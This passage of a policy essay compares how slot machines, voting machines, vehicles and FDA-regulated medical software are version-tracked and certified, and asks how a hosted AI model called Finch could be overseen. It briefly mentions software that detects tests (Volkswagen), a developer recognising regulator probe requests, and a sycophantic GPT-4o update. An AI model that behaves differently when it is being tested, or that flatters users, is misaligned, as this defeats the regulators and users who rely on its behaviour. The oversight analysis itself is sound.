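Rebuilding a modified system can be difficult. In a public comment on an earlier version of the rules, researchers from ACCURATE, a US research centre for voting technology, objected that the procedure for modifications was too vague and needed to cover cases where the original build environment or the file hashes are no longer available. Without the original environment, the same source code can produce a different program file, so a mismatch would prove little. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Testing and Certification Program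 Manual Version 3.1* (2024) states that participation is voluntary at the federal level, which also leaves a legal gap in the scheme.

### Vehicles

Car manufacturers can update much of a vehicle's software over the air. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, links these updates to type approval, the permission to put a vehicle model on the market. The manufacturer must first show that it has a sound system for managing updates, and the certificate for that system lasts at most three years.

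The identifier is called RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of the UN regulation that the software has to satisfy. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so its software would have an R79SWIN. The manufacturer chooses the identifier, which doesn't have to be a hash. The manufacturer also keeps a register for each identifier, listing the relevant software versions before and after every update and data for checking their integrity, such as hashes. The approval authority can demand the register and read the identifier from the car through a standard interface. If the car doesn't store the identifier, the manufacturer has to declare the software versions to the authority instead.

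Suppose a manufacturer corrects a minor fault in its steering software and moves from version 4.1 to 4.2. If the change doesn't affect the type approval, the R79SWIN stays the same, and the register gets an entry for 4.2 with its hash. If version 5.0 steers differently enough to need an extension of the approval, the R79SWIN has to change. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the R79SWIN uses a coarse S that suits the approval, while the register records the smaller differences between versions.

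Two cars with the same identifier may therefore run different software, and an authority that reads only the identifier won't notice. The manufacturer is also the first to assess whether an update affects the approval, as AI developers are when they decide whether an update is material. But the register gives the authority a specific record to challenge.

In 2015, US authorities revealed that the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and reduce emissions only while the test was running. The test would have misled the regulator even if a register had confirmed that the software in the tested car and the customer's car matched bit for bit.

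### Medical software and approved ranges of change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress wrote this option, the predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan must describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

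The plan for a hypothetical program that marks possible tumours on lung scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners. The manufacturer could send a new version to hospitals without another application only if it found at least 92 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set without more false alarms. If the manufacturer wanted the program to detect pneumonia as well, it would have to apply again, because that is a new medical purpose.

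The manufacturer documents each change in its quality records, and the FDA's identification rules require stand-alone software to carry its version number in the device identifier. An inspector can start from the version a hospital uses, find its test results and compare them with the plan. The FDA doesn't examine each version before release, so this check works only if the plan is specific and the manufacturer keeps honest records.

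A badly written plan could also let quality decline gradually. If it allows each version to be one point worse than the last, the tenth update could be ten points worse than the program the FDA reviewed. The plan should therefore also compare each version with a fixed minimum. The EU has a similar exemption for foreseen changes to high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models like Finch.

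### Compared with a hosted model

| Product | Who sets the identifier | Where the reference is | How someone checks the product in use | Which change needs a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine in Nevada | Independent laboratory | Hashes in the laboratory's report | The machine hashes its files at start-up and on request | A change to software that affects wins and losses |
| US voting machine | Laboratory, from the trusted build | The Commission's repository | Officials compare file hashes | A modification of the certified system |
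| Vehicle under Regulation 156 | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's register | The authority reads the identifier and consults the register | One that affects the type approval |
| Medical software with a plan | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's quality records | Inspectors compare the version's records with the plan | One outside the plan |
| Finch under the EU rules | Alder | Alder's own documentation | No routine check | None, because the EU doesn't approve versions of Finch |

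The Commission's repository would be the easiest part to copy. Alder could deposit the weights, filters and serving software of each release with an independent body, as in the escrow proposals. Training Finch takes months, so nobody could witness all of it as a laboratory witnesses a trusted build, but a laboratory could witness the last step, the conversion of the final checkpoint into the files Alder serves. The laboratory would run the conversion itself, keep both the checkpoint and the converted files, and compute the hashes. It would also have to keep the conversion software and its environment to avoid the problem that ACCURATE describes.

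Nevada's classes of change also carry over to AI models, but the boundaries need to be different. Nevada can exempt artwork because a new picture of a cherry doesn't alter the odds. Finch's weights, filters, system prompt and routing rules all belong with the control program, since each can change an answer. The exemption for approved components would be risky because parts that look fine alone can cause trouble together, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. If Alder pairs a tested filter with a tested checkpoint for the first time, it should at least run a bridging test on the pair.

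Approving every change in advance would be too slow for a model that changes weekly. If each change needed three weeks of outside testing, a year's changes would take 156 weeks of laboratory time, and every version would be out of date before its test report was ready. The cost of official review wouldn't be the obstacle, since 52 changes would cost Alder 93,600 dollars a year at Nevada's minimum charge of 1,800 dollars per modified component.

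A plan like the FDA's would suit such a model better. Alder could get advance approval for routine retraining up to a stated amount of compute, provided each release met fixed minimum scores and came with a hash. New tools or a much larger training run would need a separate decision. But Finch has no single purpose like finding tumours, so nobody can list every behaviour that matters. For example, a plan built on OpenAI's own release tests would have allowed the GPT-4o update.

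A check like Nevada's payback check could be a partial remedy. Alder could run a fixed set of requests through the live service every day and investigate if the refusal rate stayed outside the range stated in its filing for three days in a row. A regulator could run its own set without Alder's help, though Alder might recognise the requests.

Inspecting the files in use is harder, because an official can't open a cluster the way an inspector opens a slot machine. Nevada has addressed part of this problem for online gambling by requiring the core servers to be in the state unless the Board's chair allows otherwise. The EU could similarly require Alder to serve European users from listed data centres that officials may enter. Officials could then choose servers at random and hash the stored files. They would still need attestation or complete logs from Alder to learn which weights were loaded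 in memory and used to answer users.

Nevada can also insist on cooperation because *Approval of gaming device or inter-casino linked system required* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2019) allows disciplinary action against anyone who operates an unapproved device. A manufacturer that learns its approved device no longer complies must report it within three business days. Alder has no similar duty to report that Finch no longer matches a filed hash, because it doesn't have to file one.
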